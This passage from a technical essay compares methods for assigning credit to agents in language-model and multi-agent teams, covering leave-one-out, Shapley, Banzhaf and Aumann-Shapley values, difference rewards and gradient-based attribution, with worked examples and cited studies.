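| Myerson | All, with unconnected parts valued separately | Only if links connect all agents | Only for agents with equivalent links | No, a relay can earn a share |

The table gives the scores for the team of a researcher, a coder and a reviewer. In the Owen column, the researcher and the reviewer form one group and the coder forms another. If the researcher and the reviewer are both linked to the coder, the Myerson value equals the Shapley value, because those two agents achieve nothing without the coder, whether or not cooperation is limited to linked agents.

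| | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.183 | 0.175 |
| Coder | 1.0 | 0.675 | 0.683 | 0.7 |
| Reviewer | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 0.975 | 1 | 1 |

The sums come from splitting the team's success rate into the gains that each set of agents adds. The coder alone solves 0.4 of the tasks. Pairing the coder with the researcher adds 0.3, and pairing the coder with the reviewer adds 0.2. The full team scores 1.0, so the remaining 0.1 requires all three agents.

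Removing an agent destroys every gain that depends on it, so leave-one-out credits each gain in full to every agent involved. The coder's 0.4 counts once, the two pair gains (0.5 in total) count twice, and the three-agent gain (0.1) counts three times, so the credits sum to 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.7. The Banzhaf value splits a pair's gain in half, as the Shapley value does. But it gives each agent only a quarter of the three-agent gain, because the other two agents are both present in only one of four coin-toss outcomes. A quarter of that 0.1 is therefore left unassigned, and the Banzhaf values sum to 0.975.

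The sum of 1.7 is not in itself a defect, because each score measures the effect of a separate change to the team, and these effects need not add up to the team's total. The scores are therefore not portions of that total, and the coder can score 1.0 even when the other two agents contribute a lot.

### Three games with the same shares

The difference between the methods is clearest with two agents, A and B, who together achieve an outcome of 1:

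| Game | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value divides the credit equally in all three games. A developer who sees only the shares cannot tell whether deleting agent A would halve the team's success, end it or leave it unchanged. The Banzhaf value doesn't help, because with two agents it equals the Shapley value. Leave-one-out gives the right answer in each case. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove that leave-one-out violates efficiency, using the game in which both agents are needed, where its scores add up to 2.

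Leave-one-out can also mislead in the last game. Both agents score 0, so a developer who deletes every agent with a score of 0 deletes both and loses the entire payoff. Each score is correct only for deleting that agent while keeping the other.

With more than two copies, the loss of credit can be partial. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, a 2026 paper on training a model to find varied solutions, gives a set of identical solutions a joint value that grows with the logarithm of their number. With the constants in its formula set to 1, four copies are worth ln 5, or 1.61. Each copy has a Shapley share of 0.40 but a leave-one-out score of only 0.22, so the leave-one-out scores together account for little more than half of the value. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* prefers the Shapley value because it divides the whole joint value among the copies.

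In a team of two, an agent's Shapley share is the midpoint between its score alone and its leave-one-out score. If the leave-one-out score is higher than the share, the agents depend on each other, and if it is lower, they overlap. In larger teams, the gap between the two mixes the agent's relations with all the other agents, so an agent that duplicates one and depends on another can have no gap.

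An agent's score when working alone is a poor guide to its value in a team. Feng and colleagues compared models' solo scores with their leave-one-out scores in five pools of three to eight language models, using twelve datasets and twelve ways of combining models, such as debate or routing each question to one model. When they grouped the results by pool and type of method, the two scores had no statistically significant correlation in 12 of the 15 groups, and the correlation was at most 0.29 in the other three. The leave-one-out measure may explain some of this, because strong general-purpose models tend to solve the same questions, so each gets a low leave-one-out score however good it is. The Shapley share would probably correlate more closely with the solo score, because it includes that score as one of its terms.

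### Estimating the average from random orders

Leave-one-out tests the full team and one reduced team for each agent, so n agents require n + 1 configurations. Five agents require 6 configurations, compared with 32 for the exact Shapley value, and ten require 11, compared with 1,024. Each configuration is run on a whole set of tasks, usually several times. With 100 tasks and three runs of each, five agents require 1,800 task runs for leave-one-out and 9,300 for the Shapley value, not counting the empty team.

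For larger groups, researchers usually use permutation sampling, which takes a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, the analyst starts with the empty coalition and measures the outcome after each player joins. A player's estimated share is its average contribution over the sampled orders.

Adding the players one at a time in a single order takes n + 1 measurements and gives a new sample of every player's contribution, as *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) notes. Using the same order for all the players does not weaken the error guarantee for any one player's estimate, according to *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013).

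Suppose an analyst of the programming team draws only two orders, researcher–coder–reviewer and coder–reviewer–researcher. The researcher adds 0 in the first order and 0.4 in the second, an average of 0.2. The coder averages 0.55 and the reviewer 0.25. These estimates add up to 1 because the changes within each order add up to the full team's value, but they wrongly rank the reviewer above the researcher. An analyst therefore can't use the sum of sampled shares to check their accuracy.

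How many orders are enough? A proof in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) implies that T orders keep every share within ε of its exact value with probability at least 1 − δ if

T ≥ (2r² / ε²) × ln(2n / δ),

where r is the range of the outcome measure. For 20 players, an outcome between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.05 and a probability of 95%, this comes to about 5,350 orders, or roughly 100,000 coalition values. The formula covers the worst case, and fewer orders often suffice. Tang and colleagues compared sampled with exact shares for 20 actions (four agents over five time steps) in their simulated economy and market, using five language models. With a sample size of 1,000, the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares typically exceeded 0.99, where 1 would mean identical proportions.

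That is good agreement, although cosine similarity depends mainly on the largest shares. At a similarity of 0.99, the vector of sampled shares can still be off by about 14% of its magnitude. An error of that size hardly affects the actions that dominate an event but could easily reorder the minor ones.

Sampling can also require too much computation. For a simulation with 1,000 agents, *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* calculates that sampling 1,000 orders would take a million evaluations per run. Each evaluation takes longer with more agents, and the total of about a billion operations made sampling impractical for the planned experiment.

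### Noise from the models

These calculations assume that the value of a coalition is a fixed number. A language model may respond differently each time, so running a team gives only an estimate of v(S). Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of programming agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. The success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used for each task. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model always choose its most probable output.

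A leave-one-out score is the team's measured score with an agent minus its measured score without that agent. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about 2.1 points, so a single comparison can't reliably distinguish an agent that adds 2 points from one that adds nothing.

Shapley shares are less affected by this noise because they combine many measurements. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if the errors of different coalitions are independent, the variance of a share is a weighted sum of the coalitions' variances. In a team of five where every coalition except the empty one has the same standard deviation σ, the standard deviation is 1.41σ for a leave-one-out score, 0.42σ for a Shapley share and 0.35σ for a Banzhaf value. Much of this difference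 arises because the Shapley and Banzhaf calculations use more runs. Running each of leave-one-out's six configurations five times, which takes about as many runs, lowers its standard deviation to 0.63σ.

Randomness can also break efficiency. In the Shapley formula, each intermediate coalition appears with a plus sign in one agent's contribution and a minus sign in another's, and the two cancel. Naudot and colleagues, who apply Shapley values to the parts of a single prompt, show that this cancellation fails if the model generates a new answer each time a coalition appears in the formula. Storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it restores efficiency, but it doesn't make the shares more accurate, because they then depend on a single random result for each coalition.

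More runs reduce the error, but slowly. In the experiments in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), the variance of the estimates was roughly inversely proportional to the number of sampled games, so halving the error takes about four times as many games.

Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value when outcomes are noisy. They scored the images in a training set by how much each improved an image classifier, and repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between repetitions was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so both rankings were almost entirely noise. They proved that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors before two clearly different players swap ranks. Agent rankings should be much more stable, because an agent matters far more to a team of five than a single image does to a classifier.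 The Banzhaf value also has only a slight advantage over the Shapley value in small teams, judging by the figures of 0.35σ and 0.42σ.

### How far the rankings agree

If leave-one-out and Shapley scores rank agents the same way, leave-one-out, which needs less computation, is enough for choosing which agent to change. Lu and colleagues compared the two rankings on their four benchmarks. Averaged over benchmarks and team layouts, the rank correlation was 0.82 for removal, 0.77 for prompt optimization, 0.70 for imagined removal and 0.66 for model replacement (0.63 in the paper's appendix). In a ranking of five agents, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so these averages reflect a few small differences in order.

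The Owen and Myerson rankings were closer to the Shapley ranking, but largely by construction. Lu and colleagues put the orchestrator in one group and the workers in another, so the Owen value equals the Shapley value in teams without an orchestrator. The Myerson value differs from the Shapley value only in centralized teams, where the workers have no direct links to one another.

Agreement was highest in teams with an indispensable agent, partly because both methods rank that agent first. An indispensable agent also shifts the other agents' Shapley averages toward large coalitions. In a team of an orchestrator and five workers that achieves nothing without the orchestrator, a worker adds nothing to any coalition that lacks it, which rules out most small coalitions. The comparison with the full team, the only one leave-one-out uses, then makes up a third of the weight on coalitions that include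 the orchestrator. It would make up only a fifth if the orchestrator were present in every coalition.

When Lu and colleagues kept the indispensable agent in every coalition, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.113 on average. Some of the agreement therefore comes from coalitions that score at or near zero, and is weak evidence of how the remaining agents compare with one another. The same caution applies to the finding in *Agent That Matters* that leave-one-out is a reliable substitute for the Shapley and Banzhaf values in MetaGPT, where the Product Manager was indispensable.

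Redundancy has the opposite effect. Two of the five workers on WorkBench have the same role and tools for customer records and email. If one is missing, the other can take over, so leave-one-out gives both almost nothing, while the Shapley value credits each for what it adds to smaller teams without the other. For removal on WorkBench, the correlation between the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings was only 0.50 in the independent layout and 0.10 in the decentralized one. It was 0.90 in the centralized layout, where an orchestrator was indispensable.

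The duplicate pair may be only part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues report that leave-one-out scores were close to zero for most agents, including some with tools that no other agent had. When scores are that close together, noise can determine their order. The result was similar when Lu and colleagues ran the WorkBench agents on DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-5.4, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.10 in the same two layouts.

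Feng and colleagues found weaker agreement where no agent was indispensable and the agents overlapped a lot. They compared the scores of four related 7-billion-parameter models, specialized in mathematics, coding, long texts and general instructions, across four datasets and four ways of combining the models. The Pearson correlation between leave-one-out and exact Shapley values was 0.66, but the rank correlation was only 0.42, and with the Banzhaf value it was 0.31. Nearly all the leave-one-out scores were lower than the Shapley values, as expected when models have overlapping skills. A rank correlation of 0.42 is too low to support Feng and colleagues' claim that leave-one-out tracks the exact value closely, if the purpose is to rank the models.

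A different ranking matters to a developer only if it leads to worse decisions. Lu and colleagues therefore changed the top-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on, and averaged the success rates over the steps. Leave-one-out did worse than the Shapley value by an average of 0.004, where a typical success rate was 0.38. The largest difference in any setting was 0.040, and the average difference was 0.005 with other language models.

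These results are good evidence that leave-one-out is adequate for such decisions, although the test is not very demanding. All rankings give the same result when either no agents or all agents have been changed, and the comparison included no random ranking to show how much worse a bad order would do. Duplicate agents could also do harm when changes are based on scores computed only once, for the full team. On WorkBench, removing the agent ranked first by leave-one-out raised success by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%, but removing more agents eventually lowered success by 10 to 24%.

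Leave-one-out used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens than the Shapley value, depending on the benchmark and the type of change. For removal on PlanCraft, leave-one-out cost $213 and the Shapley value cost $705. The saving for removal is smaller than one would expect from the number of configurations, because leave-one-out runs only nearly complete teams, which use more tokens than the small teams in the Shapley average.

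For a developer who will change one agent, leave-one-out is therefore the better choice because it requires fewer runs and measures the intended effect directly. If the developer may remove several agents, it would be sensible to recompute the scores after each removal or to test removals in pairs as well. In a team of five, testing pairs adds ten configurations, for a total of 16, half the 32 needed for the full Shapley calculation. The pair tests would also reveal any two agents that compensate for each other's absence.

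### Difference rewards and COMA

Leave-one-out credit is older than language-model agents. Researchers who train teams by reinforcement learning know it as the difference reward, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. In the notation of Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, agent a receives

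Dᵃ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u⁻ᵃ, cᵃ)),

where r is the team's reward, s is the state of the environment, u is the set of actions that all the agents take, and u⁻ᵃ is the same set without agent a's action. In the second term, a default action cᵃ takes the place of agent a's own. Nothing agent a does can change that term, so any action that raises its difference reward also raises the reward of the team.

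The method needs a simulator to compute the second term, and someone has to choose the default action, which raises the baseline problem again. But a simulator also makes it possible to control for luck. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) replays a single step of a fire with and without one agent's firefighting, using the same random draw both times. This is hard to do with language models. According to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, each intervention can rewrite the context that later agents read and trigger different responses.

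Foerster and colleagues proposed a method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), that needs neither extra simulations nor a default action. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to predict the return Q, the total future reward, from the state and everyone's actions. The credit for agent a's action is

Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) × Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′)).

The sum runs over all the actions u′ available to agent a, and πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) is the probability that the agent takes u′ given its history τᵃ. The baseline is the average predicted return of these actions, weighted by their probabilities, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If an agent chooses an action with a predicted return of 0.8 three quarters of the time and one with 0.4 otherwise, the baseline is 0.7. The better action then gets a credit of +0.1 and the worse one −0.3. COMA significantly outperformed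 the other methods of its type that Foerster and colleagues tested in battles from the computer game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit.

Unlike a leave-one-out score, COMA's credit measures how good an agent's choice was compared with its usual choices. A coder that always takes the same excellent action therefore gets a credit of 0, even though removing the coder would ruin the team. The comparison is useful for training but not for deciding whether to keep the agent.

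COMA's baseline requires a list of possible actions, and nobody can list every message a language model might write. *The Trace Is the State* argues that language teams don't need a critic to estimate what a different message would have led to, because a developer can substitute that message and continue the run from there. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) says that Shapley credit often takes too much computation for training on long texts, and builds counterfactual baselines that take less and suit each agent's role.

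Difference rewards take less computation than Shapley values and can still be better at identifying which contributions mattered. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), they picked out the decisive turns of a conversation more accurately than approximate Shapley values did, with a hit rate of 0.40 against 0.35 for the top-ranked turn. The paper's explanation is that Shapley values spread credit across coalitions and are noisy when the sample contains few orders. A larger sample would reduce the noise but not the spreading, which is a property of the Shapley value itself.

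In some training methods, subtracting the team's result without the agent makes no difference. Feng and colleagues trained one model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to work with three larger models that did not change. They started from a leave-one-out reward, which is the team's score on a question minus the average score of the other three models on it. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. The subtracted score is the same for every attempt, so it cancels, and the model learns what it would learn from the team's score alone. Training on the team's score produced the best collaborator in 21 of 24 settings. The subtracted score can affect learning only if it varies between attempts at the same question, as it does in SHARP, which masks a worker's part of each run.

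## Gradients and path integrals

Leave-one-out and Shapley scores require runs in which some agents are missing. A gradient could avoid those runs. It measures how fast the outcome changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A computer can find the gradient for every input at once by working backwards through the calculation that produced the outcome. However, a gradient describes only small changes around what actually happened.

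*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with an output that rises from 0 to 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is 0, even though removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0. A search agent that returns twice as many documents as its team can use would get a gradient score of 0 for the same reason.

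### Why a gradient stops at a message

A neural network has a gradient because each step in it is a smooth calculation, but the steps between agents that exchange text are not smooth. A language model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and then picks one. A slight change in the model's input shifts the probabilities slightly, but the word it picks either stays the same or switches to a different one, such as from "buy" to "sell". The gradient of the outcome with respect to a message is therefore zero or undefined.

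Many models are also closed, so their providers return text but not the internal numbers needed to compute a gradient. For this reason, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* works from the written record of a run. Tools also interrupt the gradient, since a test suite either passes a program or fails it, with no slope between the two results.

*NeuroMAS* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a team of language agents without differentiating through the text they write. It uses REINFORCE, a standard method that makes whatever an agent wrote more probable in proportion to the reward that followed. The gradient for an agent's parameters is the average of r × ∇ log π, where r is the reward and π is the probability of the text the agent wrote. Every agent receives the same r, so this gradient is useful for training but doesn't measure how much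 each agent contributed to a particular result.

The "textual gradients" in recent work on prompts are written judgements based on the record of a run, not derivatives. In *FlowBot* (2026), a language model describes how one step's output should change so that the next step would perform better, and the system passes this description back to the earlier step. Such judgements don't dependably improve agents. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, found that policies written by people raised the success of two small agents in text-based games by 5 points, while policies that a model derived from the agents' own runs did not reliably beat a fixed prompt.

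### What can be differentiated instead

An open model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by small amounts even though the word can't. *GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to compute gradients between language agents. When an agent replies to messages from several others, the method differentiates the probability of that reply with respect to the embeddings of each message. It keeps the message with the largest gradient and repeats the step for the agent that wrote it, tracing a path back from the final answer. A language model then uses the path and a written description of what was wrong with the answer to rewrite the agents' prompts.

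These gradients measure how strongly one message influenced the next, and the method accounts for the team's success only through the written description. A message can be influential without being harmful. The gradients also hold only for tiny changes in the embeddings, most of which don't correspond to any actual word. Yang and colleagues warn that such a first-order measure may miss complex interactions between agents.

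The results are promising but uneven. On MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues about hotels, trains and similar bookings, a team of Qwen-3-32B agents tracked every user requirement correctly in 54.4% of turns with the best version, up from 28.9%. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the best score rose from 13.0 to 24.3, compared with 22.6 for a single agent. The evaluation did not include prompts rewritten along a randomly chosen path, so it is hard to tell how much the gradients contributed.

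In Yang and colleagues' experiments, better attribution went with better prompts for only one of the two models. They tested attribution by checking whether each path included the workers responsible for the subject of the dialogue, and two of their four ways of summarizing a gradient did best on this test with both models. With Qwen, the same two also led to the best prompts. With Llama-3.3-70B, they did worse than the other two on five of the six performance measures, and one of them cut the rate of successful dialogues from 57% to 7%.

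Another way to restore the gradient is to have agents pass one another the internal states of their models instead of text, as in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate*, do this with the key-value cache, the stored states that a model reuses as it generates text, and point out that gradients can then cross from one agent to the next. They use the gradients for training, which in their procedure changes only the last agent. An analyst could use the same gradients for attribution, but they would explain a team that exchanges internal states rather than one that exchanges text. As Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *StateBridge*, turning internal states into words discards information, so an agent that reads text may respond differently from one that receives the states.

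The remaining option is to leave the language models out of the derivative. An analyst describes each agent by a few numbers, then writes down or trains a smooth function that maps all the agents' numbers to the outcome. COMA's critic, which predicts a team's future reward from its state and actions, is a trained function of this kind. The gradient of such a function is easy to compute, but it explains the function rather than the language models.

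### A smooth version of the programming team

The value function of a team has a gradient too, even if nothing inside the team is differentiable. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended the value function from whole coalitions to partial participation. Each agent gets a number between 0 and 1, the probability that it takes part, and the extension gives the expected outcome when the agents join independently with those probabilities. For the researcher, coder and reviewer, with probabilities r, c and k, it is

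f(r, c, k) = 0.4c + 0.3rc + 0.2ck + 0.1rck.

Each coefficient is a joint effect, the gain that a set of agents adds to the team's success rate, and is multiplied by the probability that the whole set takes part. If the coder always takes part, the reviewer never does and the researcher does half of the time, then f = 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, halfway between the scores with and without the researcher.

The slopes in the three directions are

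- researcher: 0.3c + 0.1ck
- coder: 0.4 + 0.3r + 0.2k + 0.1rk
- reviewer: 0.2c + 0.1rc

At different points, these slopes reproduce the familiar scores:

| Where the slope is taken | Researcher | Coder | Reviewer | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | Score alone |
| All at 1/2 | 0.175 | 0.675 | 0.125 | Banzhaf value |
| All at 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Leave-one-out score |
| Average from 0 to 1 | 0.183 | 0.683 | 0.133 | Shapley share |

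Because f is linear in each variable, its slope in an agent's variable equals the difference in f between that agent's presence and absence. At full participation, this difference is the leave-one-out score. At the midpoint, each agent participates with probability 1/2, and Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, proved that the slope there is the Banzhaf value in every game.

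The last row moves all three probabilities together from 0 to 1, along the diagonal of a cube, and averages the slope on the way. For the researcher, the slope at probability t is 0.3t + 0.1t², and its average is 0.15 + 0.033 = 0.183. To see why this gives the Shapley share, imagine that each agent arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. Every order of arrival is then equally likely, and an agent that arrives at moment t finds each of the others already present with probability t. As *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out, the slope at t is the agent's expected marginal contribution under exactly that condition:

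∂f/∂xᵢ (t, …, t) = Σ t^|S| (1 − t)^(n − 1 − |S|) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

A developer can learn more about how agents work together from the slopes along the diagonal than from their average, the Shapley share. If two agents together score 1, each has a share of 0.5 whether each independently adds 0.5, both are needed or either suffices. But each agent's slope stays at 0.5 in the first case, rises from 0 to 1 in the second and falls from 1 to 0 in the third.

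Using the extension does not by itself reduce the number of runs. A coder with a probability of one half is present in half of the runs, and the expected outcome still depends on how each coalition performs, so computing the extension exactly for n agents requires the same 2ⁿ values as the Shapley formula.

### The Aumann–Shapley value

The saving comes from taking the same kind of average along a function that does not depend on coalitions. Suppose that a smooth formula f gives the outcome from the agents' features, such as how often each one posts. Let x be the actual features and x′ a baseline, for example no posts from anyone. The Aumann–Shapley value of agent i is

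φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

All agents move together from the baseline x′ to x as α goes from 0 to 1. The formula averages the slope of f in agent i's direction along this path and multiplies the average by agent i's total change. If an agent has several features, its value is the sum of their values. The values of all the agents add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed this value in the 1970s for games with so many players that each is negligible. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the same formula, which they call Integrated Gradients, to explain how a neural network uses the pixels of an image or the words of a text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that the two calculations are the same. The formula also gives the right answer for the flattening function from the start of this section. The slope is 1 over the first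 half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

Researchers already use it on text within a single language model. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) scores the words in a model's chain of reasoning this way, using a meaningless padding token as the baseline, and combines the scores by segment. For attribution among agents, the agents' features take the place of pixels or words.

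The calculation is fast. Sundararajan and colleagues typically needed 20 to 300 steps along the path, regardless of the number of features. But the result can differ from the Shapley value. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) points out that the Shapley value depends only on the corners of the cube, where each player is fully present or fully absent, while the Aumann–Shapley value depends on the interior.

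If two agents are both needed, the outcome is 1 when both take part and 0 otherwise. The formulas ab and a²b both give these outcomes when a and b are each 0 or 1, so the Shapley values are 0.5 each under either formula. The Aumann–Shapley values are also 0.5 each under ab, but under a²b agent A gets 2/3 and agent B gets 1/3. The difference comes entirely from the values the formulas assign to partly present agents, which no run of the team could test if each agent is either present or absent.

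The points between the baseline and the input are sometimes meaningful. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3. This could describe a writer who produces one report and a checker who could check three, where only checked reports count. The Aumann–Shapley value gives all the credit to the writer, who is the bottleneck, while the Shapley value gives each of them half. A manager deciding whom to give more time would prefer the Aumann–Shapley answer, but it would mislead a manager deciding whether either could leave, because no reports would count without the checker.

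The two values tend to converge in very large groups. If a million agents each contribute a little and join in random order, those present at any moment are a roughly representative sample of the whole population. Increasing every agent's participation together, from zero to full, is then a good substitute for averaging over orders, as long as the formula is smooth and no small group dominates.

The axioms do not settle which value to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) presents Aumann–Shapley as only one of several ways to extend the Shapley value to continuous quantities. The original argument that Integrated Gradients is the unique choice also had a gap, because it relied on cost-sharing theorems. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that these theorems assume functions that never decrease and shares that are never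 negative, neither of which holds for neural networks in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) repaired the claim with four other sets of axioms. Preferring Integrated Gradients on axiomatic grounds therefore means accepting one of those sets, which go beyond efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom.

### Attribution for 1.67 million users

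*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* applies the Aumann–Shapley value to the social network Bluesky. Its data cover 1,671,587 active users over 14 days in April 2026 and five topics: Mythos (a technology topic), Trump's tariffs, the Masters golf tournament, Earth Day and WrestleMania. Three features describe each user: a for followers, b for posts on the topic and c for replies received on the topic, each on a logarithmic scale. The study then defines four outcomes:

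- Linear: the average of a + b + c over all users.
- Heat: log(1 + A × B × C), where A, B and C are the averages of the three features.
- Variance: the variance of a + b + c across users.
- Gini: half the average absolute difference in a + b + c between two users.

The study divides users into the top 1% by followers, the next 9% and the remaining 90%, which it calls the long tail. It compares the whole population with panels of 100 users, the sort of sample that a small simulation might use. The main type of panel draws its members at random from the 5% of users who are most visible, judged by followers and activity on the topic. For Mythos, the top two tiers together received these shares of the outcome:

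| Outcome | All users | Panel of 100 visible users |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17% | 96% |
| Heat | 24% | 48% |
| Variance | 52% | 99% |
| Gini | 43% | 99% |

The study's headline result is the rise from 24% to 48% under the heat formula. The study calls the two results structurally opposite, which is too strong here because the long tail still has 52% of the heat in the small panel. The shift is much larger under the other three formulas. The top 1% gained share in all 20 combinations of topic and formula, but under the heat formula the gain on a single topic was about as large as the variation between random panels.

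For the heat formula, the path integral has a simple solution. User i's fraction of the total is

⅓ × ( aᵢ/Σa + bᵢ/Σb + cᵢ/Σc ),

the average of the user's shares of all followers, all posts and all replies, as measured on the logarithmic scales. This makes the result much easier to interpret. The long tail receives 76% of the heat because, as 90% of the population, it holds most of these totals. A third of the credit always goes to follower counts, so a user who never mentioned the topic still receives some. And credit for a reply goes to the user who received it, while the one who wrote it gets nothing for it.

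The linear formula depends even less on what users did. It gives the three tiers 2.1%, 15.2% and 82.7% on all five topics, to one decimal place. Most users probably posted nothing on any given topic, so follower counts dominate the sum.

The simple solution is also fast to compute. Attributing the heat to a million users takes about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary computer, because the computer only has to add up three columns of numbers and divide. Sampling 1,000 joining orders for the same formula took about 15 minutes, which is still feasible. Shapley values are impractical for language agents because the agents have to be rerun, which neither of these calculations requires.

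### When a small panel can be corrected

The study proves that if the outcome is an average over agents of some function of each agent's own features, multiplying the shares from a small panel by a single factor always gives each panel member's share in the full population. Outside this class, there are some formulas and populations for which no single factor works.

The proof uses three agents with features 1, 1 and 2. The outcome is the sum of the products of all pairs, divided by the square of the number of agents. For the full group, the products are 1, 2 and 2, and the outcome is 5/9. The Aumann–Shapley value splits each product equally between its two agents:

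| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full group: value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| Full group: share | 30% | 30% | 40% | |
| Agents 1 and 3 only: value | 1/4 | – | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Agents 1 and 3 only: share | 50% | – | 50% | |
| Factor needed | 5/3 | – | 5/4 | |

Agent 1's share in the full group must be multiplied by 5/3 to give its share in the panel, and agent 3's by 5/4, so no single factor works for both. In the panel, the two agents split a single product equally. In the full group, agent 2 forms a product of 2 with agent 3 but only 1 with agent 1, so agent 3's share is larger than agent 1's. The ordinary Shapley value gives the same numbers, since it also splits the product of two agents equally. The problem arises whenever an agent's contribution depends on who else is present, whether or not the method uses gradients.

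The theorem establishes failure only for particular formulas, including this one and the variance. It leaves open whether every formula outside the class must fail somewhere, and it does not give the size of the error. Even where a factor exists, computing it requires the total for the whole population, which a small study lacks.

Such a factor also doesn't correct the shares of the three tiers, because multiplying every share in a panel by the same number leaves the proportions between tiers unchanged. Under the linear formula, where the theorem guarantees a factor, the top 1% still rose from 2% of the population's outcome to about 22% of the panel's, because around 20 of the 100 panel members came from that tier. The study acknowledges that most of the shift comes from how it drew the panel.

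The study measures how badly rescaling fails by finding the best single factor for each panel and reporting the remaining error relative to the size of the panel's shares. For panels of visible users, the error was 0.10 to 0.30 for heat, about 0.9 for variance and 0.97 or more for Gini. The panel members still kept almost exactly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.99 or higher, so the error matters little to a researcher who only wants to rank the members of a panel.

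Random panels also do much better. For variance, the error after rescaling was 0.046 with 100 random users and 0.0016 with 100,000. With a random sample of 100,000, the three tiers received 3.9%, 19.5% and 76.6% of the heat, compared with 3.7%, 19.9% and 76.4% when everyone was included. The study's own figures suggest that a large random sample would be enough for such outcomes, although its abstract calls full-scale attribution a requirement. A panel built from prominent users should not be used to measure how much prominent users matter.

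### What the fixed formula leaves out

The Bluesky analysis uses the recorded activity of human users and runs no language agents. When the calculation fades a user in or out, other users' features change only along the preset path. In reality, if a popular account fell silent, the replies to it would disappear and other users might post more or less. The study explicitly defines "driving" a phenomenon as having a large share of the attribution, and makes no claim about what would have happened without the user. It also applies the method to three simulations with up to 1,000 agents, including a deletion test, but the outcome in these is also calculated from the agents' features by a smooth formula. The method has not been tested with a million agents on an outcome that language models themselves determine.

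This limits what the results can show about emergence. The heat formula multiplies three averages, so it depends on users jointly, but the analyst built that dependence into the formula. Any interaction that produced the posts and replies happened before the calculation, and the attribution uses those posts and replies as fixed inputs.

The choice of baseline also affects the ranking more than the main results suggest. With heat as the outcome and 10,000 users, baselines of zero and the population average produced the same ranking. When the study instead used each user's features on the first day, the rank correlation with the original ranking fell to about 0.1. Yet the first day is a natural baseline for identifying which users were responsible for a change during the fortnight.

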